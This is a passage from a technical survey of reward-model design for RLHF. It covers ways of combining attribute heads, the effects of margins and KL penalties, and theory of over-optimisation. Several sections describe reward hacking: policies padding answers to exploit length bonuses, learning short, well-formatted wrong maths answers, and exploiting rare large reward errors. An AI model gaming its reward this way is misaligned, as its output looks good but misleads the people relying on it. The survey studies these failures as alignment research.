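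The usual way to put heads on a common scale is to subtract each head's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both measured on a reference set of outputs. This standardising has to happen before the heads are summed. Wang, Dong and colleagues standardised the total before PPO training, which sets its scale relative to the KL penalty but doesn't change the balance between heads.

Standardising can also magnify noise. In HelpSteer2, the coherence ratings average 3.64 out of 4 and vary about half as much as the helpfulness ratings, so dividing by the standard deviation roughly doubles coherence's relative influence, even though annotators agreed much less about coherence, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.43 against 0.79 for helpfulness. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *STAGE* that a common numerical range doesn't make scores comparable in meaning.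 One standard deviation of safety may matter far more than one of verbosity, and the weights have to reflect that judgement.

### Fixed and learned weights

NVIDIA released two reward models trained on HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* and NVIDIA's *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*, with 340 billion and 70 billion parameters. For developers who want a single score, it recommends these weights:

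| Attribute | 340B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | −0.40 |

With the 340B weights, an output rated 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence and 2 for both complexity and verbosity scores 5.24. Raising verbosity by one point lowers the score by 0.33, but raising both verbosity and complexity by one point increases it by 0.14, even though the correlation between complexity and helpfulness in the ratings is only 0.18. A policy could exploit this by making its outputs longer and more complex. For training policies, Wang, Dong and colleagues used only helpfulness, correctness and coherence, with weights of 0.65, 0.8 and 0.45.

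NVIDIA found the recommended weights by searching for the best accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with an accepted and a rejected output. The 340B model reached 92.0%, and using its helpfulness head alone lowered that by about one point. The weighted sum's real advantage may be even smaller, because the weights were tuned on the same benchmark. Helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, so moving weight from one to the other changes few rankings, which helps explain why the models have different weights for helpfulness.

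Weights can also come from preference pairs. If head k gives a gap of g_k, a developer can freeze the heads and choose weights α_k to minimise

−log σ(α_1 g_1 + α_2 g_2 + … + α_K g_K)

The K weights can be fitted to preference data with the same Bradley-Terry loss, leaving only K numbers to learn. Williams used logistic regression on human preferences to combine separate preference models for twelve principles, such as factuality and conciseness, each trained on labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Only the model for avoiding sycophancy received a negative weight, so people tended to prefer the more sycophantic output. A single Bradley-Terry head would have learned the same preference, but without a separate weight that showed it. Setting the negative weight to zero or above slightly lowered accuracy on the dataset but may have brought the score closer to what developers want.

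### Weights that depend on the prompt

If the weights are fixed, each head has the same weight for a question about explosives as for one about algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a gate, a small network that takes the prompt as input and outputs one weight per head. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The paper's model, ArmoRM, has 19 attribute heads on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbone.

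Suppose output A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while B scores 0.4 and 0.9. On a risky prompt, the gate might weight helpfulness at 0.3 and safety at 0.7, so A scores 0.41 and B 0.75. On an algebra prompt, the weights might be 0.95 and 0.05, so A scores 0.87 and B 0.43. For any one prompt, the heads are equivalent to a single linear head, but that head varies between prompts. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, uses the plain average of ArmoRM's 19 weight vectors as an approximation and does not try to reduce the gate to one direction. The gate depends only on the prompt, so a policy can't shift the weights by changing its answer.

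Most of the heads correlated with verbosity, and non-negative weights can't cancel a shared bias. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head, choosing the multiple so that the corrected head had zero correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback dataset. This correction also removes any real benefit of longer answers that the heads had learned. The correlation isn't guaranteed to stay at zero on the outputs of an optimised policy, which may combine length and quality in ways that UltraFeedback doesn't contain.

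ArmoRM's heads were trained on ratings from eight datasets and then frozen together with the backbone, while the gate was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs from ten datasets. The loss multiplies the gated score by a trainable number that starts at 100, so a gap of 0.01 initially counts as a gap of 1. On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. The gain was largest on difficult chat pairs (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), but accuracy was lower on ordinary chat (96.9 against 99.4). ArmoRM was also trained on a lot of additional data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the heads or the gate.

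### Rules that stop one score from compensating for another

In any sum with positive weights, a high enough score on one head makes up for a low score on another. Meta avoided this in its Llama 2 chat models by switching between two separate reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, whose scores lie between 0 and 1:

- It used the safety score if the prompt carried a tag for prompts likely to draw unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15.
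- It used the helpfulness score in all other cases.

Meta then reversed the sigmoid with the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), and standardised ("whitened") the results so that they balanced properly with the KL penalty.

An answer to an untagged prompt with a helpfulness score of 0.95 and a safety score of 0.10 gets logit(0.10) = −2.20 before whitening. If its safety score rises to 0.16, it gets logit(0.95) = 2.94. Helpfulness can't compensate for a safety score below the threshold, but above it, the combined score doesn't reward the policy for becoming safer on untagged prompts. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. The other 45% would have been scored on helpfulness alone unless their prompts were tagged.

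Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a smoother rule. They call an output good on some property if people would prefer it to a reference output. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an output with score r is good with probability σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's score. If the judgements on different properties are independent for a given output, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking logarithms gives the combined score

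log σ(r_1 − r_1,ref) + log σ(r_2 − r_2,ref) + …

Suppose one output has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The logits add up to 4.39 for both outputs, so a plain sum of Bradley-Terry scores ties them. The products of the two chances are 0.81 and 0.45, so with β = 1 the transformed score multiplies the odds of the balanced output over the other by about 1.8.

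Each term is the offset loss with its sign reversed and the reference score in place of the margin. Its slope is σ(r_ref − r), which shrinks towards zero as the score rises above the reference. If one score is 4 above its reference and another is 1 below, their slopes are 0.018 and 0.73. The policy then gains about forty times as much from a small increase in the weak score as from the same increase in the strong one. A margin in the reward model's loss doesn't have this effect, because the policy still receives the raw score, so each extra point adds the same amount of reward.

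The researchers tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with two reward models of 220 million parameters. They used a larger reward model to evaluate whether each output beat the starting policy's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores, both in best-of-n with up to 191 samples and in PPO. It did better even when the policy had drifted little from the starting policy, which the researchers attribute to the better balance between the two properties. At high KL divergence, the raw-score sum's results got worse and the difference grew. The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the two small models, so it could miss errors that all three share.

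In a separate test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid curve changed nothing. This fits the algebra, since subtracting the same constant from every score for a prompt has no effect on a KL-penalised policy. Applying the curve with a reference of zero made results worse, which also fits, since the curve is meaningless when the zero of the score differs arbitrarily between prompts.

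Other rules also favour balanced scores. Tong and colleagues weight each score r, scaled from 0 to 1, in proportion to e^(1 − r), so lower scores count more. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 then combine to 0.35, while two scores of 0.5 combine to 0.5. In Dorka's *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024), each attribute head predicts a range of possible ratings, and a gate mixes these ranges. Training a policy with an extra penalty on the low end of the mixed range produced fewer extremely bad answers.

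The choice of rule does not always matter. Williams compared a weighted sum with the minimum, a soft minimum, a lower quantile, the median and the geometric mean of the principle scores. The rules were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, and GPT-4-Turbo's comparisons of the resulting GPT-2 policies showed no difference beyond noise. All of them beat a single preference model trained on general principles. However, the experiment didn't optimise policies progressively harder against each rule, and the log-sigmoid sum showed its largest advantage under that kind of pressure.

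### A preference head and attribute heads on one backbone

Preference pairs are plentiful but coarse, and attribute ratings are detailed but scarce. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train both kinds of head at once. Their loss is

Bradley-Terry loss of the preference head + squared error of the attribute heads

and both terms change the shared backbone, which ArmoRM's attribute training left frozen. After training, the score can be the preference head alone, the mean of the attribute heads, or an average of the two.

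In their main test of over-optimisation, the reward models and the policy all started from Gemma 2B. The preference pairs came from a set of 80,000, and the ratings came from the part of HelpSteer2 that overlaps with it, so the ratings added labels for the attribute heads but no new texts. The researchers then optimised policies on prompts from a different dataset, using PPO and best-of-n with up to 405 samples. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward.

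Averaging two separately trained models, one for preferences and one for attributes, gave a steadily rising gold reward under PPO, but in best-of-n the average did worse than the plain preference model because the attribute model was weak. Joint training beat both under both methods. It also beat ODIN, which has separate heads for quality and length and whose gold reward fell during PPO. When training and test prompts came from the same dataset, the plain model's gold reward rose and then fell under PPO while its proxy reward kept climbing. The jointly trained model's gold reward kept rising in the same setting.

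The jointly trained preference head did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute heads, so most of the benefit seems to come from training the backbone on the ratings, and little from combining the scores. With the larger Mistral 7B as the backbone and unfamiliar prompts, the plain model showed no clear over-optimisation, although joint training still gave higher gold rewards.

Accuracy on held-out pairs improved as well. With 40,000 preference pairs and Gemma 2B, the preference head scored 71.0 on RewardBench, compared with 64.2 without the attribute heads. The attribute heads gained more. With Mistral 7B, their mean rose from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench. A gated version with 8 billion parameters matched ArmoRM at 90.4 and used 20,000 rated outputs, compared with ArmoRM's 585,000.

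Zhang and colleagues also prove that the mean attribute score is at least c times the preference score minus a constant ε, and use this to explain why the preference head suffices. The inequality is weak evidence for this because the theorem assumes bounded hidden states, which makes both scores bounded, so some ε will satisfy the inequality for any two heads. It is informative only if ε is small. Even then, a higher preference score only raises the guaranteed minimum of the mean attribute score, and the mean attribute score itself may not be higher.

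### When adding heads cancels errors

Suppose each of K heads reports the quality of an output plus an error, all the errors have variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in the average is

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With five heads, the typical error falls to 45% of a single head's if the errors are independent, but only to 92% if their correlation is 0.8. Ensembles, which average several models that predict the same preferences, rely on the same effect. Attribute heads on one backbone take the same hidden state as input and are often trained on ratings by the same annotators, so their errors are likely to be correlated. Heads trained only through their total amount to one head, so summing them can't cancel errors in this way.

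Adding a poor head can make the combined score less accurate even before any optimisation. If one head has a typical error of 1 and another has an independent error of 3, their plain average has an error of 1.58, which is worse than the better head alone. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 reduce the error to 0.95. The weak attribute model in the best-of-n experiment may have done harm in this way.

However, a policy doesn't sample errors at random. Suppose one head of five has the length bonus of 0.01 per token from the earlier example. Averaging reduces the bonus to 0.002 per token, but a policy that pads its answers by 1,000 tokens still gains 2 points, which is worthwhile if the other heads' scores are harder to raise. A component without errors can also be easy to raise if its weight is too high, like the user-feedback signal in the GPT-4o update.

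### When the policy improves only the easy components

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem using reward components with almost no error. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics problems with an equally weighted sum of three rewards: one for a correct answer, one for the required format and one for keeping within a length limit. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the correctness reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers.

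The training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose six answers are wrong but well formatted and short, and score 2 points each. One is correct but breaks the format and the length limit, so it scores 1, and the last fails on everything and scores 0. The average is 1.625, so GRPO makes the only correct answer less likely and the six wrong ones more likely. Once all eight answers are wrong in the same way, their scores are equal and the group provides no training signal. The sum has the right maximum, since an answer that satisfies all three criteria would score 3 points, but the policy stops producing the answers it could learn from to reach that score.

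After training with equal weights, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 55.9% to 37.5%. To fix this, the researchers recalculated the weights during training, raising the weight of any component that lagged behind the others, fluctuated or had stopped improving. Accuracy then rose to 60.7%. The format and length scores were lower than with equal weights, as was the average of the three criteria (66.8 against 75.4), so the equal-weight total was a poor measure of success on these problems.

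Equal weights were a poor choice because they made format and length together worth twice as much as correctness. Fixed weights of 1.5 for correctness and 0.75 each for format and length raised accuracy to 45.9%, still below that of the untrained model. Under those weights, a correct answer that fails on format and length scores the same as a wrong answer that meets both criteria. It is unclear from this experiment how well a fixed correctness weight large enough to break that tie would have worked.

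The damage also depended on the algorithm and the starting model. Equal weights gave 54.3% accuracy with PPO and 52.5% with GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises the rewards separately before adding them. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with equal weights and GRPO.

The same researchers trained policies on three of ArmoRM's heads: helpfulness, correctness and coherence. These scores are highly correlated, so a policy can't easily raise one while neglecting the others, but the extra heads also add little information. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, training with equal weights raised the average of the three scores from 57.9 to 78.9 out of 100, and adaptive weights raised it to 79.5. ArmoRM supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so this experiment could not have detected a policy that exploited an error common to all three heads.

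## Mathematical results on optimising a learned score

A margin usually widens a reward model's score gaps. Under a KL penalty, wider gaps act like a weaker penalty, and simple algebra gives the exact size of the effect. Whether the extra optimisation does harm depends on the errors in the scores. Theorems about those errors need stronger assumptions than the algebra does.

### Score gaps and the KL penalty

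The best policy for the KL-penalised objective gives each output, as before, a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(score/β). Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, trace this formula to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof. Let Z be the sum of these products over all outputs. For any policy, the objective then equals

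β × log Z − β × KL(policy, best policy)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when the policy is the best one. The formula also implies that a policy fully optimised against a learned score falls short of the best policy for the true reward by β times its KL divergence from that best policy. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) states this result as a lemma.

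Only the ratio score/β matters, so multiplying every score by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of outputs identically and still produce different policies.

Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, β = 1, and 75% of labellers prefer the first. The score gap that minimises the plain loss is 1.10, which raises the first output's probability from 0.5 to 0.75. An offset margin of 1 widens the gap to 1.78 and raises the probability to 0.86. The policy's KL divergence from the reference more than doubles, from 0.13 to 0.28 nats. Raising β to 1.62 would bring the probability back to 0.75.

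No single β cancels the margin's effect on every pair, because a margin widens small score gaps by a larger factor than large ones. The table shows the better output's probability at three levels of agreement, with an offset margin of 3. In the last column, β is high enough to return the 75% pair to 75%.

| Labellers who prefer it | No margin, β = 1 | Margin 3, β = 1 | Margin 3, β = 3.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
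| 55% | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Even after β is retuned, a constant margin makes the policy separate two responses more sharply when the preference between them is close, and less sharply when it is clear. An experiment that compares a margin loss with the plain loss at the same β measures the combined effect of this change and a weaker penalty.

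### Methods that ignore the scale

Rescaling the scores can't change which output best-of-n selects, but it does affect soft best-of-n. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino describe this variant, which picks one of the n samples, each with probability proportional to e^(score/β). With two samples and β = 1, it picks the higher-scoring one 75% of the time when the scores differ by 1.10 and 86% of the time when they differ by 1.78.

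In reinforcement learning, whitening (standardising the scores) cancels any factor common to all of them, so β has the same meaning for every reward model. But whitening across prompts also makes the effect of β depend on how far apart the prompts' average scores are. If two prompts each have two outputs, scoring −1 and 1, the standard deviation is 1 and the gap between outputs stays at 2. Adding 10 to both scores for one prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the best policy for the raw scores under a KL penalty. However, it raises the standard deviation to 5.1 and reduces the whitened gap to 0.39, so the same β restrains the policy about five times as strongly.

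GRPO usually standardises scores within each prompt's group of outputs, which removes the prompt's offset and scale. Four outputs scoring 0, 0, 0 and 0.01 then give the same training signal as four scoring 0, 0, 0 and 1. A margin that stretched all of a prompt's gaps equally would therefore have no effect, but one that changed the relative spacing of three or more outputs would. This assumes the developer standardises the score before adding the KL penalty. If the penalty is already part of the reward, stretching the score makes the penalty a smaller share of the total.

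### How selection favours errors

Suppose the gold reward, which stands in for true quality, and the reward model's error are independent, each with a standard normal distribution over the reference policy's outputs. The proxy reward is their sum, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the output that best-of-100 selects has an average proxy reward of 3.55. Gold reward and error have equal variance, so each contributes half of this average, or 1.77, even though the error averages zero over all outputs.

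Selecting by the gold reward itself would have achieved 2.51, which is 0.74 more than the 1.77 achieved by selecting with the proxy. The gold reward still keeps rising with n, because a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward. Doubling the proxy scores leaves the gold reward at 1.77, while halving their typical error raises it to 2.24, so a margin can help best-of-n only by changing the errors.

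A KL penalty gives a similar result. Because the error is independent of the gold reward, the factor e^(proxy/β) splits into e^(gold/β) × e^(error/β), and the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of gold rewards. The average gold reward is therefore 1/β, the same as with a perfect reward model. But the error doubles the policy's KL divergence from 1/(2β²) to 1/β². At equal KL divergence, the gold reward is 71% of what a perfect reward model would give, the same ratio as in best-of-n.

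Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that quality has no upper limit, that the error is independent of quality, and that both have light tails, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. Under these assumptions, expected quality under the optimal policy rises without limit as β falls towards zero.

### What makes quality fall

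Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A policy that produces outputs with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred raises its average proxy reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. With errors above a million, one output in 100,000 is enough for the same gain, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the first policy would have a divergence of about 5,000 nats. Gold reward hardly changes under these heavy-tailed errors because the outputs with huge errors are no better than average.

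The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They also prove that if the proxy's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of outputs selected for scoring above a proxy threshold approaches the reference policy's average as the threshold rises.

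Rare, large errors have this effect even when they are bounded. Suppose a reward model is perfect except that one output in a thousand, chosen regardless of quality, gets 100 extra points. The table compares the gold rewards from best-of-n using this model and using the model with normal errors.

| n | Perfect score | Normal errors | Rare 100-point errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
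| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.37 |

At n = 1,000, the reward model with normal errors gives better results than the one with rare errors, even though it ranks only 75% of random pairs correctly, compared with 99.9%. For much larger n, the gold reward with rare errors starts to rise again, because several samples have the 100-point bonus and the one with the highest quality scores highest. If the errors had a truly heavy tail, increasing n would keep turning up larger errors.

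Light-tailed errors can also cause a decline in quality if they depend on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other outputs have no error. The average error is zero at every level of quality. Average quality is about 0.74 among outputs with a proxy reward above 1, but only 0.34 among those above 3, because most of the latter have quality between −1 and 1 and a large error. Kwa and colleagues say average quality approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but the correct limit is 1, because among the outputs with errors, those with quality near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold. Their conclusion still holds, because average quality doesn't increase without limit as it would with independent light-tailed errors.

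Errors that grow outside the training data can do more damage. Let x measure some feature of an output, such as thoroughness, with a standard normal distribution under the reference policy. Suppose that true quality is x − x²/8, which peaks at x = 4, but the reward model has learned the score x. Almost no pair sampled from the reference policy would reveal the mistake, since a wrong ranking needs two values of x that add up to more than 8. Under a KL penalty, the best policy shifts the average x to 1/β:

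- With β = 0.25, the average x is 4, and average quality rises from −0.13 to 1.88 at a KL divergence of 8 nats.
- If a margin doubles every gap and β stays the same, the average x is 8, and quality falls back to −0.13 at 32 nats.

Best-of-n barely passes the peak, even with 60,000 samples, because the largest x among them averages about 4.3.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether their errors were light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-Chat had an approximately normal distribution, although scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for strings with extreme scores. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and result in a KL divergence of 13 nats, more than that of best-of-60,000 sampling. Based on this evidence, they think that dependence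 between error and quality best explains the declines that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

### When every label agrees

When every labeller prefers the same output, no finite reward gap between the two outputs minimises the Bradley-Terry loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that with an infinite gap, the best policy never produces the rejected output, whatever the strength β of the KL penalty. They add that limited data makes unanimous labels common. Even if 80% of people prefer an output, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time, and with only one labeller the result is always unanimous.

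The argument concerns the limit of training. With two equally likely outputs and β = 10, the reward gap has to reach 46 before the rejected output's probability falls to 1%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models in practice underfit such labels by a wide margin, and that this is crucial for keeping the policy close to the reference. They were more concerned about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. In a simulation with three outputs and one label for each pair, DPO converged to producing only the top output at every penalty strength they tried.

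Like the plain loss, the offset loss has no finite optimum here, whereas the hinge and squared losses do. The offset loss's margin also makes the gap grow faster. If a pair's gap starts at 0 and grows at a rate equal to its push, then after 100 units of training it reaches 4.6 under the plain loss and 7.5 under the offset loss with a margin of 3. With β = 1, the rejected output's probability is then 1% under the plain loss and 0.05% under the offset loss.

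### Finite target gaps

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to log-odds, which have no upper limit. On that scale, raising a preference from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability that a labeller prefers the policy's output to a comparison output, minus the KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect.

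In practice, IPO uses a squared loss on the policy's implied score, which is β times the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference probability. The loss pulls the gap between the two outputs' implied scores towards ½, so it is the squared margin loss with m = ½. If a share p of labellers prefers an output, the best gap is p − ½. The penalty therefore has an effect again even when all labellers agree. In that case, if the two outputs start out equally likely, the preferred one ends up with a probability of 0.51 for β = 10, 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.993 for β = 0.1.

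The uniqueness theorem for IPO assumes that the comparison data cover every output the reference policy can produce. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a counterexample with three outputs, where labellers compare only the first two. With β = 1 and unanimous labels, the loss fixes the ratio of the first two probabilities at 1.65 but leaves the third probability unrestricted. Probabilities of 0.62, 0.38 and 0 minimise the loss, and so do 0.062, 0.038 and 0.9. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this its main objection to IPO, because real data almost never impose enough constraints. A finite margin in a reward model has the same limitation because it also applies only to labelled pairs.

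*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how the best policy under IPO also depends on which outputs labellers see as comparisons. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. If most of the comparison outputs are C, B has a higher win rate than A, but if nearly all are A or B, A has the higher win rate.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, obtain a finite target for a reward model in a different way. Their model takes some example comparisons along with the prompt. Its two output heads, one for the score and one for confidence, together define a probability distribution over the share of people who would prefer the accepted output. The loss is lower when the predicted share is high, but it includes λ times the KL divergence of this distribution from a uniform one, in which all shares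 are equally likely. This KL term applies to the reward model's predicted distribution and is separate from the penalty on the policy.

Hong and colleagues prove that the loss on a pair has exactly one minimum, at a gap of

log(1 + 1/λ)

For λ = 1, the gap is 0.69 and the predicted preference is two thirds, which matches the standard Bayesian estimate after one vote with a uniform prior. For λ = 0.1, the gap is 2.40. The researchers divide λ by the number of examples, so starting from λ = 0.5, the target gap rises from 1.10 with one example to 3.50 with 16.

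The target gap is smaller when labels disagree. If a share p of the labels favours one output, the same calculation gives a gap of log[(1 + p/λ) / (1 + (1 − p)/λ)] under the Bayesian loss. This is smaller than the gap under the plain loss, whereas an offset margin makes the gap larger. For p = 0.75 and λ = 0.5, the gap is 0.51 under the Bayesian loss, 1.10 under the plain loss and 1.78 with an offset margin of 1.

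The proof assumes that the scores for each pair can be set freely, so it doesn't show that a network trained on many pairs reaches the optimum. Hong and colleagues say that it guarantees prevention of reward model over-optimisation, but by over-optimisation they mean predicted preferences that approach 100%. A policy can still exploit a finite score that ranks outputs wrongly. Limiting the score gap within each pair also doesn't limit the whole range of scores, since ten gaps of 0.69 along a chain of outputs add up to 6.9.

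### Why a small error can cause a large loss

Regret is the difference between the true reward of a good comparison policy and that of the policy actually obtained. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how large it can be when the reward model's error is small on average. They measure the error as the mean squared difference between learned and true reward on the reference policy's outputs, written ε². Up to constants and logarithms, best-of-n has a regret of at most

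R × C/n + √(n × ε²)

The rewards lie between 0 and R, and C measures how rare the comparison policy's outputs are under the reference policy. If the comparison policy always gives one answer, and the reference policy gives that answer with probability 1%, then C is 100. As n grows, the first term falls because the samples are more likely to include a good output, and the second rises because they are also more likely to include one with a large error. Huang and colleagues prove that for some reward models the regret does grow in proportion to √n × ε, so a small average error does not ensure low regret when n is large.

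The same happens under a KL penalty. Suppose the reward model correctly scores 999 outputs in a thousand at 0.5, but gives the remaining one, which is worth 0, a score of 1. The mean squared error is 0.001. The table gives the probability of the worthless output after full optimisation with a KL penalty and with a chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared penalty grows with the square of the ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities.

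| Penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05, or doubled scores |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 13% | 96% |
| Chi-squared | 0.6% | 1.1% |

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains how KL and chi-squared penalties differ. When scores range from 0 to R, a KL penalty lets the policy make an output up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as before, while a chi-squared penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β. Doubling the scores squares the first limit but at most doubles the second, so a policy with a chi-squared penalty would be much less sensitive to score gaps stretched by a margin. The drawback is that the chi-squared penalty limits rare excellent outputs just as tightly. The theoretical guarantee for the paper's method also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5.

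In both cases the average error is small because the reference policy rarely produces the outputs with large errors. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) makes this precise for the KL penalty by expressing the regret in terms of the variance of the error under policies that lie between the one optimised for the learned score and the one optimised for the true reward. The variance under the policy that collected the data can be far smaller.

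Lamparth and colleagues study corrections that remove one bias from a reward model. They prove that no measurement on a fixed set of test outputs can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the policy to another bias or lowers true reward, even if the tester knows the true reward of every test output. In their experiment, a length penalty made a Llama model's answers shorter as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The theorem concerns corrections for known biases and doesn't cover margin losses, but pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs has the same limitation. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring the optimised policies' outputs as well, and tracking several biases at once, is enough to distinguish the cases.

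More data doesn't always prevent a learned reward from producing a bad policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which this happens even though the learned reward minimises the training loss exactly. An agent can pass through a state with a true reward of −1 to reach one with a large reward. The comparisons reflect long-term prospects, so the learned reward for the first state is higher because of what comes after it. A policy that maximises the learned reward stays in that state and receives a true reward of −1 at every step. The example depends on decisions made over several steps, so it doesn't carry over directly to a reward model that scores whole outputs.

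Some reward model errors are harmless or even useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares two rewards that differ only in how they score a mediocre output. Policy-gradient training can take much longer to find the best output when the mediocre one scores higher, so underrating mediocre outputs can speed up learning. A reward model's total error therefore doesn't determine how useful the model is for training.

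### How close the theory comes to margins

The best-of-n bound is poorly suited to comparing margins. Doubling all the scores usually increases the squared error, which weakens the guarantee, but best-of-n still selects the same outputs. A comparison of two losses would first have to put their scores on a common scale.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a margin defined as the true reward gap between the best output and the runner-up, which doesn't depend on the training loss. The proof separates prompts where this gap is small from those where it is large. Picking the runner-up loses little true reward when the gap is small, and a reward model needs a large error to rank the two outputs in the wrong order when the gap is large.

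*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest result to a theory of target gaps. It assumes that every output has a numerical rating and compares two ways of using the ratings. The first fits each rating separately, while the second fits the difference between the ratings of two outputs for the same prompt, which amounts to a squared loss with that difference as the margin.

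Fitting differences between ratings, like the Bradley-Terry loss, ignores anything that raises or lowers all of a prompt's ratings equally, so the reward model doesn't have to learn it. When the model is one of a finite set of candidates, this eliminates an error term from Lee and colleagues' bound that no amount of data would otherwise remove. Another error term shrinks with the total number of ratings instead of the number of prompts, so having four outputs per prompt cuts it to a quarter. For linear models, neither method is always better. Differences between outputs can carry less information than the outputs themselves, so fitting them may give noisier estimates when prompts have little effect on the ratings.

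Lee and colleagues convert these error bounds into regret bounds, but only if the reference policy's data cover the outputs that matter. They mention reward models trained with a margin inside the Bradley-Terry loss but don't analyse them. None of the other theorems shows that such a margin reduces errors on the outputs an optimised policy produces. It would have to reduce those errors to improve best-of-n, or to improve a KL-penalised policy by more than a change in β could.

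## Tests of margin losses on held-out pairs

If a margin does more than spread the scores further apart, a reward model trained with one should rank new pairs correctly more often. Pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs is the easiest test of this because it requires no policy training. Published results range from a small loss of accuracy to a gain of 13 points, with margins taken from sources including annotators' ratings, GPT-4 and the reward model's own scores.

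### Margins from ratings of preference strength

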